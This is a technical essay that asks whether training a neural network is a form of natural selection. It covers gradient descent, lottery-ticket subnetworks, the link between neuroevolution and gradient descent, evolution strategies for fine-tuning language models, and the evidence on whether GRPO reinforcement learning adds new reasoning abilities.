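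Arthur considers the objection that these changes are not really random, because the gradient biases them. He replies that admitting biased searches does little harm, since breeding also involves human control over how offspring vary and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. But a breeder influences offspring by choosing which dogs become parents. She cannot make the puppies of two short-legged dogs tend to have shorter legs than their parents, whereas the gradient acts on the new variation itself.

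A more serious difficulty is that the bias produces all the improvement. Spinning the wheels of the lock makes no progress on average unless the correct letters stay in place, whereas in gradient descent the step itself leads towards a lower loss. If engineers made every step the same length, however large the gradient was, good states would no longer last longer than bad ones, but the network would still improve until it came within about a step's length of the best values. Adam, a widely used optimiser, already goes some way towards this by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The network would also improve if engineers removed the randomness by using all the training data at every step. Training would stop working, however, if they removed the direction that the gradient supplies, and direction isn't one of Arthur's three conditions.

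Parameter states also last longer towards the end of training, partly because the engineers chose a learning-rate schedule that shrinks the steps. This reason is unrelated to the quality of the states.

Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly "to stimulate ideas". He also distinguishes cumulative selection from natural selection, and says that a lone system like the lock undergoes only cumulative selection. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that training and natural selection belong to the same family. Wright's argument requires the stronger claim that training is a kind of natural selection.

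Grimmer (2026) offers a different, mathematical defence in *Direct From Darwin*. He rejects the common assumption that evolution works without gradients, since biologists have long had equations in which a population's average traits climb a gradient of fitness. He derives stochastic gradient descent from such equations and concludes that it faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population once the programmer adds a particular kind of random noise. The Adam optimiser also needs a small alteration. But the parameters in this simulation represent the average of a group whose members vary, and an actual training run has no such group. Ordinary training also doesn't add the required noise. The derivation shows that a close relative of gradient descent can model selection, but not that selection occurs in training.

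### Training as development

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) also applies evolutionary theory to language models, but not to the training run itself. Dalla Riva calls gradient descent within a run "developmental optimisation". In his scheme, the counterpart of an organism is a whole trained model with fixed parameters, and models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, train smaller models to imitate them, or use them as a basis for the next generation. Training, like the growth of an embryo, is part of what happens between parent and offspring.

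His reasoning can be put like this:

1. The mathematical theory of natural selection applies to things that pass on inherited differences and reproduce at rates that depend on how well they perform.
2. Whole models and their lineages can meet this description, because developers copy and build on successful models and abandon others.
3. The successive states of a model within a single run do not meet it.
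4. Therefore, selection can occur among models, while gradient descent within a run is part of each model's development.

The comparison with embryonic development fits pretraining better than Arthur's account does. An embryo passes from one stage to the next without competing with its earlier self. But the comparison is imperfect, because an embryo develops under the influence of genes that selection has already shaped, while a network starts pretraining with random parameters and gets most of its information from text. "Learning" would describe getting information from text at least as well as "development" does.

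Dalla Riva wants to use theorems about populations, so he looks for something that behaves like a population, but he does not argue that selection is impossible without one. Arthur wants to explain adaptation where there is no population. They could agree on every fact about how a training run works and still use "selection" differently. Even at the level where he does expect selection, Dalla Riva thinks his assumptions are more plausible for controlled populations of tiny models than for the commercial market.

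### Are the variants inside the network?

Another proposal is that the missing population lies inside the network. Deleting some of a network's connections leaves a smaller network, called a subnetwork, and a large network with random weights contains an enormous number of these. Perhaps a few are good from the start, and training selects them while the rest lose their influence. Nielson and Elton cite two well-known experiments to support a view of this kind.

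Engineers can often delete more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, yet a network that starts out that small is usually harder to train. To investigate this, Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up closest to zero, and reset the rest to the random values they had before training. Then they trained this smaller network and repeated the procedure, typically deleting 20 per cent of the remaining weights each time.

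One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of its weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 per cent left, it was also about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. They called such subnetworks "winning tickets" because they seemed to have been lucky in their starting weights. To test this, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. The 21 per cent subnetwork then took about two and a half times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

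In three larger networks that classified small photographs, winning tickets reached their lowest loss up to 3.5 times as fast as the full network, and their accuracy was up to 3.5 percentage points higher. In two deeper networks, the method found no winning tickets at the learning rate that worked best for the full networks unless the rate rose gradually at the start. Even with that gradual rise, one of the two needed a lower learning rate.

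These results give only limited support to the idea that training selects among subnetworks. A winning ticket is a good starting point, but it still needs gradient descent to become a good network. Frankle and Carbin checked whether its weights started close to their final values, and found that they moved further during training than the other weights did. They suggested that gradient descent finds and trains a subnetwork with good starting weights, but they called this an untested conjecture. Their experiments also used only fairly small image datasets.

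Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, came closer to literal selection. They left the weights unchanged and gave each connection a score. The network used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, and gradient descent adjusted the scores. A connection's score rose if its contribution would push the network towards a lower loss, and it could then replace a connection whose score had fallen.

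The researchers kept 30 per cent of the connections in a network with 69 million random weights. The resulting subnetwork of 20.6 million weights classified 73.3 per cent of the photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights did equally well, and the full network reached 78.1 per cent with ordinary training. The subnetwork's accuracy depended on how the random weights were drawn. The best version gave all the weights in a layer the same size and chose only their signs at random. Accuracy was about 68 per cent when the weights were drawn from a bell curve.

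Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S of them, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. S grows enormously as the network gets wider, so this chance shrinks towards zero. Finding a good subnetwork is a separate problem. There are around 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30 per cent of 69 million connections, so no procedure could test more than a minute fraction of them. Gradient descent found a good one by calculating which scores to raise, not by trying out the variants, although they were all there from the start.

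In both experiments, even if training does pick out subnetworks, it picks from a set that the random starting values fixed permanently. In that respect it resembles Arthur's sieve, which he excludes because it sorts beads by size but never makes new ones.

Neuroscientists have discussed the same gap in theories of the brain. *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) points out that "neural Darwinism", a theory in which experience selects among existing circuits, does not explain how the brain would keep generating new variation. For circuits to evolve, successful ones would have to pass their contents to less successful ones, and the copies would have to vary. Neither image experiment involved such copying.

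Training played a larger role in later work. Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues found that in larger image networks the method worked only if they reset the weights to their values from early in training, instead of the original random ones. In 2020 Tianlong Chen and colleagues found trainable subnetworks in BERT, an early language model from Google, but started from its pretrained weights. In both cases, gradient descent had already shaped the weights that made the subnetworks train well. BERT is also far smaller than Olmo 3, so these findings are weak evidence about how today's largest models form.

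### Why "Lamarckian" is a loose fit

Wright and Idem both compare training to Lamarck's theory of evolution. The comparison runs together two ideas:

- Inheritance of acquired traits means that offspring receive changes their parents underwent during life. The changes need not be useful. If a dog lost its tail in an accident and its puppies were born without tails as a result, that would be an example.
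- Directed variation means that new variants tend towards improvement before any selection has acted. It doesn't require the parent to have acquired anything. If mutations in a hare's eggs tended to produce faster leverets whenever foxes were about, variation would be directed even though the mother herself ran no faster.

Lamarck's giraffes involve both directed variation and the inheritance of acquired traits. Gradient descent clearly involves directed variation, but whether a training run involves inheritance is harder to say, because it has no parents and offspring. The parameters carry over from one step to the next as a person's memories carry over from one day to the next, and we don't call that inheritance. The term fits better when a developer trains a successor from a finished model's parameters, because the successor starts with what its predecessor acquired.

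Lamarck also thought that use strengthens an organ and disuse weakens it. Backpropagation matches this only in part. If the inner number in the worked example had been 0 instead of 2, the gradients on its three outgoing weights would also have been 0, so connections that carry no signal do not change. But use does not always strengthen a connection. The weights leading to "harbour" and "night" carried the same signal, yet the step would increase the first and decrease the second (which had a gradient of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0), because the error determines the direction of the change. For the question of credit, it matters more that the changes are directed than that they are inherited, because people devised the calculation that directs them.

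### Which definitions include gradient descent?

| Definition of selection | Does a pretraining run qualify? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lewontin's three conditions | No | There is no population, and every version has exactly one successor |
| Godfrey-Smith's stricter version | No | All the change comes from biased inheritance |
| Campbell's blind variation and selective retention | No | The gradient shows which way to go in advance, and the computer does not reject steps that fail |
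| Nielson and Elton's variation and selection | Yes, read generously | Variants may arise by any means, and better ones need only win out over time |
| Arthur's cumulative selection, as he defines it | Doubtful | Features must vary randomly, but the gradient directs most of the change |
| Arthur's cumulative selection, with biased variation allowed | Yes | States with a lower loss tend to change more slowly |
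| Dalla Riva's selection among lineages | No | Selection acts on whole models, and a run is part of a model's development |

Idem is right under the standard biological definition, and also under Campbell's, which does not require a population. But Idem overstates the danger that a wider definition would count everything as evolution, since Arthur's excludes sieves, genetic drift and random search. Wright can choose a definition that includes gradient descent, but only one that allows variation to be directed. Natural selection is a remarkable explanation of design because it starts from variation that has no tendency to improve anything. Gradient descent has that tendency from the first step, so the explanation has to include its sources, which are the loss, the data and the backpropagation calculation.

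## How close is gradient descent to evolution in mathematics and in practice?

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a link between gradient descent and a simple form of neuroevolution, which trains neural networks by random mutation. Other researchers have since trained language models by making random changes and moving towards the ones that score well. The proof and these experiments give some idea of how much calculating the gradient helps compared with guessing.

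### From random mutations to a gradient

The procedure uses a single network and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the loss with the current parameters.
2. Add a random number to every parameter. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², so a typical mutation has a size of about σ.
3. Calculate the loss again. If it hasn't risen, keep the mutation.
4. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU). Otherwise go back to the old parameters.

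The number β sets how strict the procedure is. If β is zero, the computer keeps every mutation and the network wanders at random. If β is very large, the computer rejects nearly every harmful mutation.

To see where the gradient comes from, take a network with one parameter, and suppose that the loss rises with slope g as the parameter increases. Mutations of +s and −s are equally likely. A mutation of −s lowers the loss, so the computer always keeps it. A mutation of +s raises the loss by about gs, so the computer keeps it with probability e^(−βgs), which is close to 1 − βgs when βgs is small. The average movement is therefore

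½ × (−s) + ½ × s × (1 − βgs) = −βgs²/2.

Mutations vary in size, and the average of s² is σ², so the average movement per trial is −(βσ²/2) × g. A gradient descent step is minus the learning rate times g, so the two match if the learning rate is βσ²/2.

The result also holds for many parameters. Whether the computer keeps a mutation then depends on its total effect on the loss, to which every parameter contributes. But the mutations of the other parameters are independent and as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, so their influence on any one parameter cancels out on average. Each parameter therefore drifts in proportion to its own slope, without anyone calculating it.

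Suppose the slope is 2, σ is 0.1 and β is 1. The average movement is −(1 × 0.01/2) × 2, or −0.01, while a typical mutation is ten times that size. In 100 trials, the parameter moves down about 50 times and up about 43 times, and the computer rejects the other 7 mutations. If the slope stays the same, the drift after n trials is 0.01n, while the random wandering is about 0.1√n. After 100 trials both are about 1, so the direction is still hard to see, but after 10,000 trials the drift is 100 and the wandering is only about 10.

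The proof works for any network architecture, but it assumes that mutations are small enough for the loss to be nearly a straight line over the distance of one mutation, and for β times the change in loss to be well below 1. In the example that product is typically 0.2, and the exact average movement is about −0.0086 rather than −0.01. The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the parameters, so the computer has to test the network on the same data before and after each mutation.

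The approximation fails if the computer rejects every harmful mutation, which corresponds to an infinite β. In this case, which Whitelam and colleagues treat separately, the average movement still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π), about 0.04 in the example, whether the slope is 2 or 200. They compare this to clipped gradient descent, in which engineers limit the size of the gradient, as the Olmo team did.

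### Tests on small networks

Whitelam and colleagues first trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, rejecting every mutation that raised the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. They repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced.

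In a third test, they set β to 1,000, so the computer sometimes kept harmful mutations. Single runs barely resembled gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still approximated it. With larger mutations, the correspondence no longer held, but the network could still learn by a different path. With very large mutations, it stopped learning.

In the published settings for the first comparison, gradient descent took a million steps and each mutation run took ten million trials, so averaging 1,000 runs took ten billion trials. Whitelam and colleagues chose tiny steps for both methods, so both could have managed with fewer. But the larger Olmo 3 model has about four million times as many parameters as their largest network, and the number of parameters greatly affects how much computation is needed.

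Suppose a network has d parameters and the slope in its steepest direction is 2. With the same σ and β, the network still moves an average of 0.01 per trial in that direction, but each mutation now changes all d parameters at random and displaces the network by about 0.1 × √d. The drift therefore needs 100d trials to match the wandering, instead of 100. For 32 billion parameters, that is 3.2 trillion trials, each of which requires running the network on the text. Backpropagation finds all 32 billion slopes in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much calculation as running the network once. Buckman, who thinks gradient descent corresponds to evolution, accepts this difference and calls backpropagation a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update.

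### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies use random changes less wastefully, by combining the results of many trials into one step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Give every copy the same tasks and score its answers.
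3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that above-average copies have positive scores and below-average copies have negative ones.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its standardised score, and average the results over all the copies.
5. Move the original model's parameters a small distance in the resulting direction, then discard the copies.

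The table shows one generation for a model with two parameters and four copies. Raising the first parameter lowers the score, and changing the second does not affect it.

| Copy | Noise on first parameter | Noise on second parameter | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.4 | −1.42 |
| B | −0.5 | +1.1 | +0.71 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.43 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.14 |
| Average of noise × score | −0.70 | +0.09 | |

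The first parameter moves down, as it should. The second moves up slightly by chance, whereas gradient descent would not have changed it. In a large model, billions of parameters may change randomly in this way.

Despite its name, this method differs from breeding because no copy survives to become a parent. The next generation descends from a blend of all the copies. Bad copies also contribute, because a negative score reverses their noise, while a dog breeder can only exclude animals with unwanted traits.

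The step approximates the gradient if the noise is small enough. Random noise of scale σ on each of d parameters displaces a model by about σ√d, so a fixed σ moves larger models further from their starting points. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that the average step converges to the gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow. If σ shrinks more slowly, the average step can grow without limit, even for some smooth and simple objectives.

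That result concerns the average over an unlimited population. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error for a finite one. If the score changes along a straight line, and the computer tries each of N random directions both forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is

(d + 1)/N × the squared length of the gradient.

To make the error as short as the gradient, a developer needs about as many directions as the model has parameters. With 30 directions and 7 billion parameters, the error would be roughly 15,000 times as long as the gradient.

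Kaya and Hashemi also compared the two methods on blocks of 256 weights inside Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They averaged the evolution strategy's estimate over 8,192 random directions and measured its cosine similarity to the gradient from backpropagation. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The result was between 0.980 and 0.984, and sampling error alone would account for almost exactly that gap below 1, so the evolution strategy was estimating the gradient. However, it needed 16,384 evaluations to estimate 256 numbers that backpropagation computes in a single backward pass.

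### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using a population of 30, although the error formula suggests that small populations should be useless for large models. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for instance 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, giving each method the same total number of practice attempts.

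| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy performed best in every comparison, using the same settings for all seven models. The team tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model, though they tried only four combinations of settings.

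A later attempt did not reproduce the large lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi and colleagues compared evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO on two models, and the two methods scored within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the discrepancy. Their result still supports the more basic finding that random perturbation can fine-tune a model with over a billion parameters about as well as reinforcement learning can.

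To explain why a population of 30 is enough, Hoy, Wang and Pan, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), cite Liang and colleagues, who found that during fine-tuning the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions. Errors in the other directions would then do little harm to performance on the task. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues had found that after Countdown training, the sizes of the parameter changes in most models were close to what a random walk would produce, even though the models had improved greatly. Most of the movement seems to have been noise, with a small part of it producing the improvement.

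The noise may still damage abilities that the task doesn't test. According to Hoy, Wang and Pan, Abdi's team found that evolution strategies made models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters forget considerably more than GRPO did, and attributed this to larger changes spread over more of the parameters. Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers and found that, for a similar reward, its behaviour changed less under the evolution strategy than under GRPO, which sometimes led it to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. But they trained it on only two questions and tested it on eight, so their result is weak evidence about forgetting in general.

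Larger populations slow training because every copy needs its own noise, and moving billions of random numbers through a processor takes time. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each grid of weights by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of about 17 million. Training with EGGROLL ran at up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply using the model. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut increases the sampling error for a grid of that size by only 0.098 per cent.

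On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model reached 35 per cent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, using the same processor for the same time. The choice of model probably helped EGGROLL. RWKV-7 isn't a transformer, and it uses so little memory that the processor could run 1,024 attempts at once with EGGROLL, against 64 with GRPO. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model with EGGROLL for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 7 to 33 per cent. They could not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory.

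In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi reported a version that tests each random direction once instead of twice. In about 29 hours, it made an average of 523 updates to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. The model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 52.8 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for EGGROLL. In separate tests of EGGROLL on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, increasing the noise from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent.

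All these models had already been pretrained by gradient descent. The only experiment here that starts from random parameters is much smaller. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer network to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did far worse than the larger ones. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes would give 8. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent, reached 3.58, but the evolved network used about 180 times as many processor-hours. The comparison also favoured the evolved network, because the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than an optimiser such as Adam.

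So evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning but take a great deal of compute for pretraining. A likely reason is that pretraining gets feedback from every token of the text, whereas in reinforcement learning a response of several thousand tokens may receive a single score, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it. Reinforcement learning therefore also depends on random variation, because the model has to try different responses. Qiu and colleagues argue that it is at a disadvantage here, since it adds randomness at every token, while an evolution strategy adds it once, to the parameters.

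### How much can one generation or one step add?

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025) compares natural selection and gradient descent by how much information each can store. The AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote it as an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that selection working on our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They cite the biologist George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* for the mathematical limits.

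A simple version of such a limit comes from counting survivors. Suppose a pair of hares has eight young and two of them live to breed. Selecting one in four takes two yes-or-no answers, so a surviving genome can gain at most 2 bits (log₂ 4) of information about what helps hares survive. If some of the young die by accident, the gain is smaller. A larger population doesn't raise the limit if the same proportion survives.

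The two-bit limit applies to information, not usefulness, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a species can adapt. In a species that reproduces sexually, selection can slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of genes in one generation, and together these shifts may improve the animals quite a lot.

An evolution strategy with a population of 30 receives 30 scores per generation. If each score can take a thousand values, it carries about 10 bits, so the model can gain at most about 300 bits about its task per generation. The random noise adds no information about the task because it is unrelated to it.

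A pretraining step receives far more information. If the loss is 2, the average token contains about 2.9 bits that the model failed to predict, and one of Olmo 3's batches of 8 million tokens contains about 23 million such bits. The step can't add more information about the text than that, and surely adds much less, because it is small and some of the text is unpredictable. But even a thousandth of the maximum would be 23,000 bits. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a thousand batches can add much more information to a network than a thousand generations can add to a genome.

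The human genome has much less total capacity than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters and so worth 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of this is repetitive DNA. At 16 bits per parameter, Olmo 3 takes up 64 gigabytes, about 85 times as much.

But storage size is only an upper limit on knowledge. The network's random starting values take up the same 64 gigabytes and contain nothing about language. A commenter on Buckman's essay suggested that the useful part of a network is probably much smaller than the parameter count implies, because engineers choose layers that suit the hardware. The comparison also assumes that parameters correspond to the genome, whereas Byrnes thinks the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, which is far smaller than 750 megabytes.

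Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference in capacity affects what each process produces. A small genome has to describe a whole brain, so selection strongly favours simple solutions, whereas gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns. But they grant that natural selection has the advantage of being able to change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a fixed network. If they are right, training takes in more information than natural selection does, but it also depends more on whoever designed the network.

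### Does the same average path make it the same process?

The proof by Whitelam and colleagues adapts a result from physics. A particle in a liquid drifts under the forces on it while molecules knock it about at random. Physicists can simulate this motion with a program that proposes random moves and rejects some of those that raise the particle's energy. The program reproduces the motion correctly when the moves are small, but that doesn't mean a real particle tries out positions and returns from the bad ones. Similarly, the proof doesn't mean that gradient descent tries out random changes to a model and rejects the bad ones.

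The equivalence does help Wright in a more limited way. Whitelam and colleagues show that blind trial and error could produce the same kind of network as gradient calculation, given the same loss, small enough mutations and enough trials, which answers the objection that only calculation could. So the abilities of a trained network don't depend on anyone having calculated a gradient. The calculation matters because pretraining a model with billions of parameters would otherwise take far too much computation.

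The similarity between gradient descent and simulated evolution doesn't support the idea that the model designs itself, because both procedures start with a loss that somebody chose. In physical systems the forces are already there, but in the sine-wave experiment Whitelam and colleagues chose what the network should reproduce. Qiu and colleagues wrote a set of correct answers and rewarded the model according to how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest one. No one writes such a formula for hares. Their fitness depends on how many young they leave, and it changes when foxes become faster.

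Replacing backpropagation with random mutation would therefore leave most of the engineers' decisions in place, including the data, the architecture and the objective. Engineers would also have more freedom over the architecture, since backpropagation only works with functions whose slopes it can calculate. Sarkar and colleagues used that freedom in their character-predicting network, which stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers.

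## Where in the making of a model are variants compared and the better kept?

Several stages in the making of a model compare alternatives, though pretraining never compares one version of the model with another. Reinforcement learning compares several answers that a model gives to the same question, engineers try several architectures before settling on one, and developers choose which published models to build on. Selection is easier to find in these stages than in gradient descent itself.

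### Eight answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is one of the two reinforcement learning methods that Qiu's team compared with evolution strategies. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A typical round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
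2. A checking program scores each answer, for instance 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer standardises the scores within the group, as an evolution strategy does.
4. Backpropagation finds the change in the parameters that would make answers with positive relative scores more probable and the others less probable. The computer takes a small step in that direction.

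Suppose that two answers out of eight are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The relative scores depend on how rare success is:

| Right answers out of 8 | Relative score of a right answer | Relative score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
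| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, contributes nothing to the training step. In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same score, so sound reasoning becomes less probable if the answer containing it went wrong at the end.

The DeepSeek team had its model write 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a trained network instead of a simple checker. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

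Here the variants exist side by side, and the model produces them before anything indicates which are right. That is much closer to Campbell's blind variation than a pretraining step is. But, as with the copies in an evolution strategy, the computer discards all eight answers, and the wrong ones influence the step as well as the right ones. The checker selects among the answers, but the parameters still move along a gradient, which changes how likely the model is to write similar answers next time.

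Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how closely this process resembles natural selection. They sort the possible answers to a question into types, such as different methods of solving it, and treat the model's probability of producing each type as its share of a population. Biologists describe changes in such shares with the replicator equation:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

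where pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. A type spreads if it is fitter than average. If the average relative score of a type counts as its fitness, GRPO obeys an equation of the same family.

The simplest case has two types of answer, right and wrong. Let p be the share of wrong answers. Under the replicator equation, p falls at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness. Under GRPO, it falls at a rate of [p(1 − p)]² times that difference, multiplied by the learning rate. The extra factor of p(1 − p) appears because gradient descent changes the scores used to compute the probabilities, not the probabilities directly. This factor is 0.19 when a quarter of the answers are right and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. After accounting for the difference in fitness, improvement is roughly 80 times slower in the second case than in the first,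 so rare successes take a long time to spread.

Two equally fit types keep the same ratio to each other under the replicator equation, but not under GRPO. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the correct type with the highest starting probability eventually crowds out the other correct types, unless they start with exactly equal probabilities. A model that can solve a problem in one common way and one unusual way will tend to lose the unusual one.

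The checker acts as the environment, and it can be wrong. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The difference, 0.6, is positive, so wrong answers still die out, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the difference were zero, neither type would have an advantage, and if it were negative, wrong answers would take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy went from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

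Some researchers have tried to train models without checking their answers against known correct ones. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which the majority answer in each group is treated as correct, and answers whose reasoning differs from the others score higher within their group. The paper calls the majority vote "selection" and the reward for novelty "variation". The standard comes from the model's own answers, although people chose the majority rule.

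### Amplifying old abilities or adding new ones

The equation for GRPO also implies that a type of answer with a starting share of zero stays at zero, because the model never writes one for the checker to reward. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice this limit applies to answers so rare that none turns up during training. If reinforcement learning can't get past this limit, it only makes the model do more often what it could already do, and the credit for the abilities themselves should go to pretraining.

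Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. This measure can reveal abilities that a single attempt might miss. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

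They compared base models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart's. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training questions from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent for single attempts, but lowered the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model had become more reliable and less varied, as we would expect from the winner-take-all result.

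A model with hundreds of attempts at a question in the AIME competition may guess the answer without valid reasoning, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly helps because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

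*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) pursues the worry about guessing further by counting an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The result weakens Yue's case in mathematics but does not affect the programming results.

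Other replies focus on how long the models had trained and on what data. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia proposed ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer, and reported that a model trained this way solved some problems that the base model failed however often it tried. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, used artificial reasoning problems so that the researchers could control everything the model had seen. It found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within reach.

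By 2026 researchers had evidence for both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had failed them when it always chose the most probable token, but it solved all 29 when allowed 64 random attempts at each. Much of what short training added was a dependable format for working through a problem and presenting the answer, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the model's outputs without changing the internal signals that represent errors in arithmetic.

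By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. This makes sense because GRPO can amplify an occasional success, and many of the problems with no successes in eight attempts are merely hard. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 85 per cent of the time.

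By the same arithmetic, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. A problem counted as "unsolvable" may therefore have been barely within the model's reach, and the experiment can't show whether solving it later took an entirely new ability.

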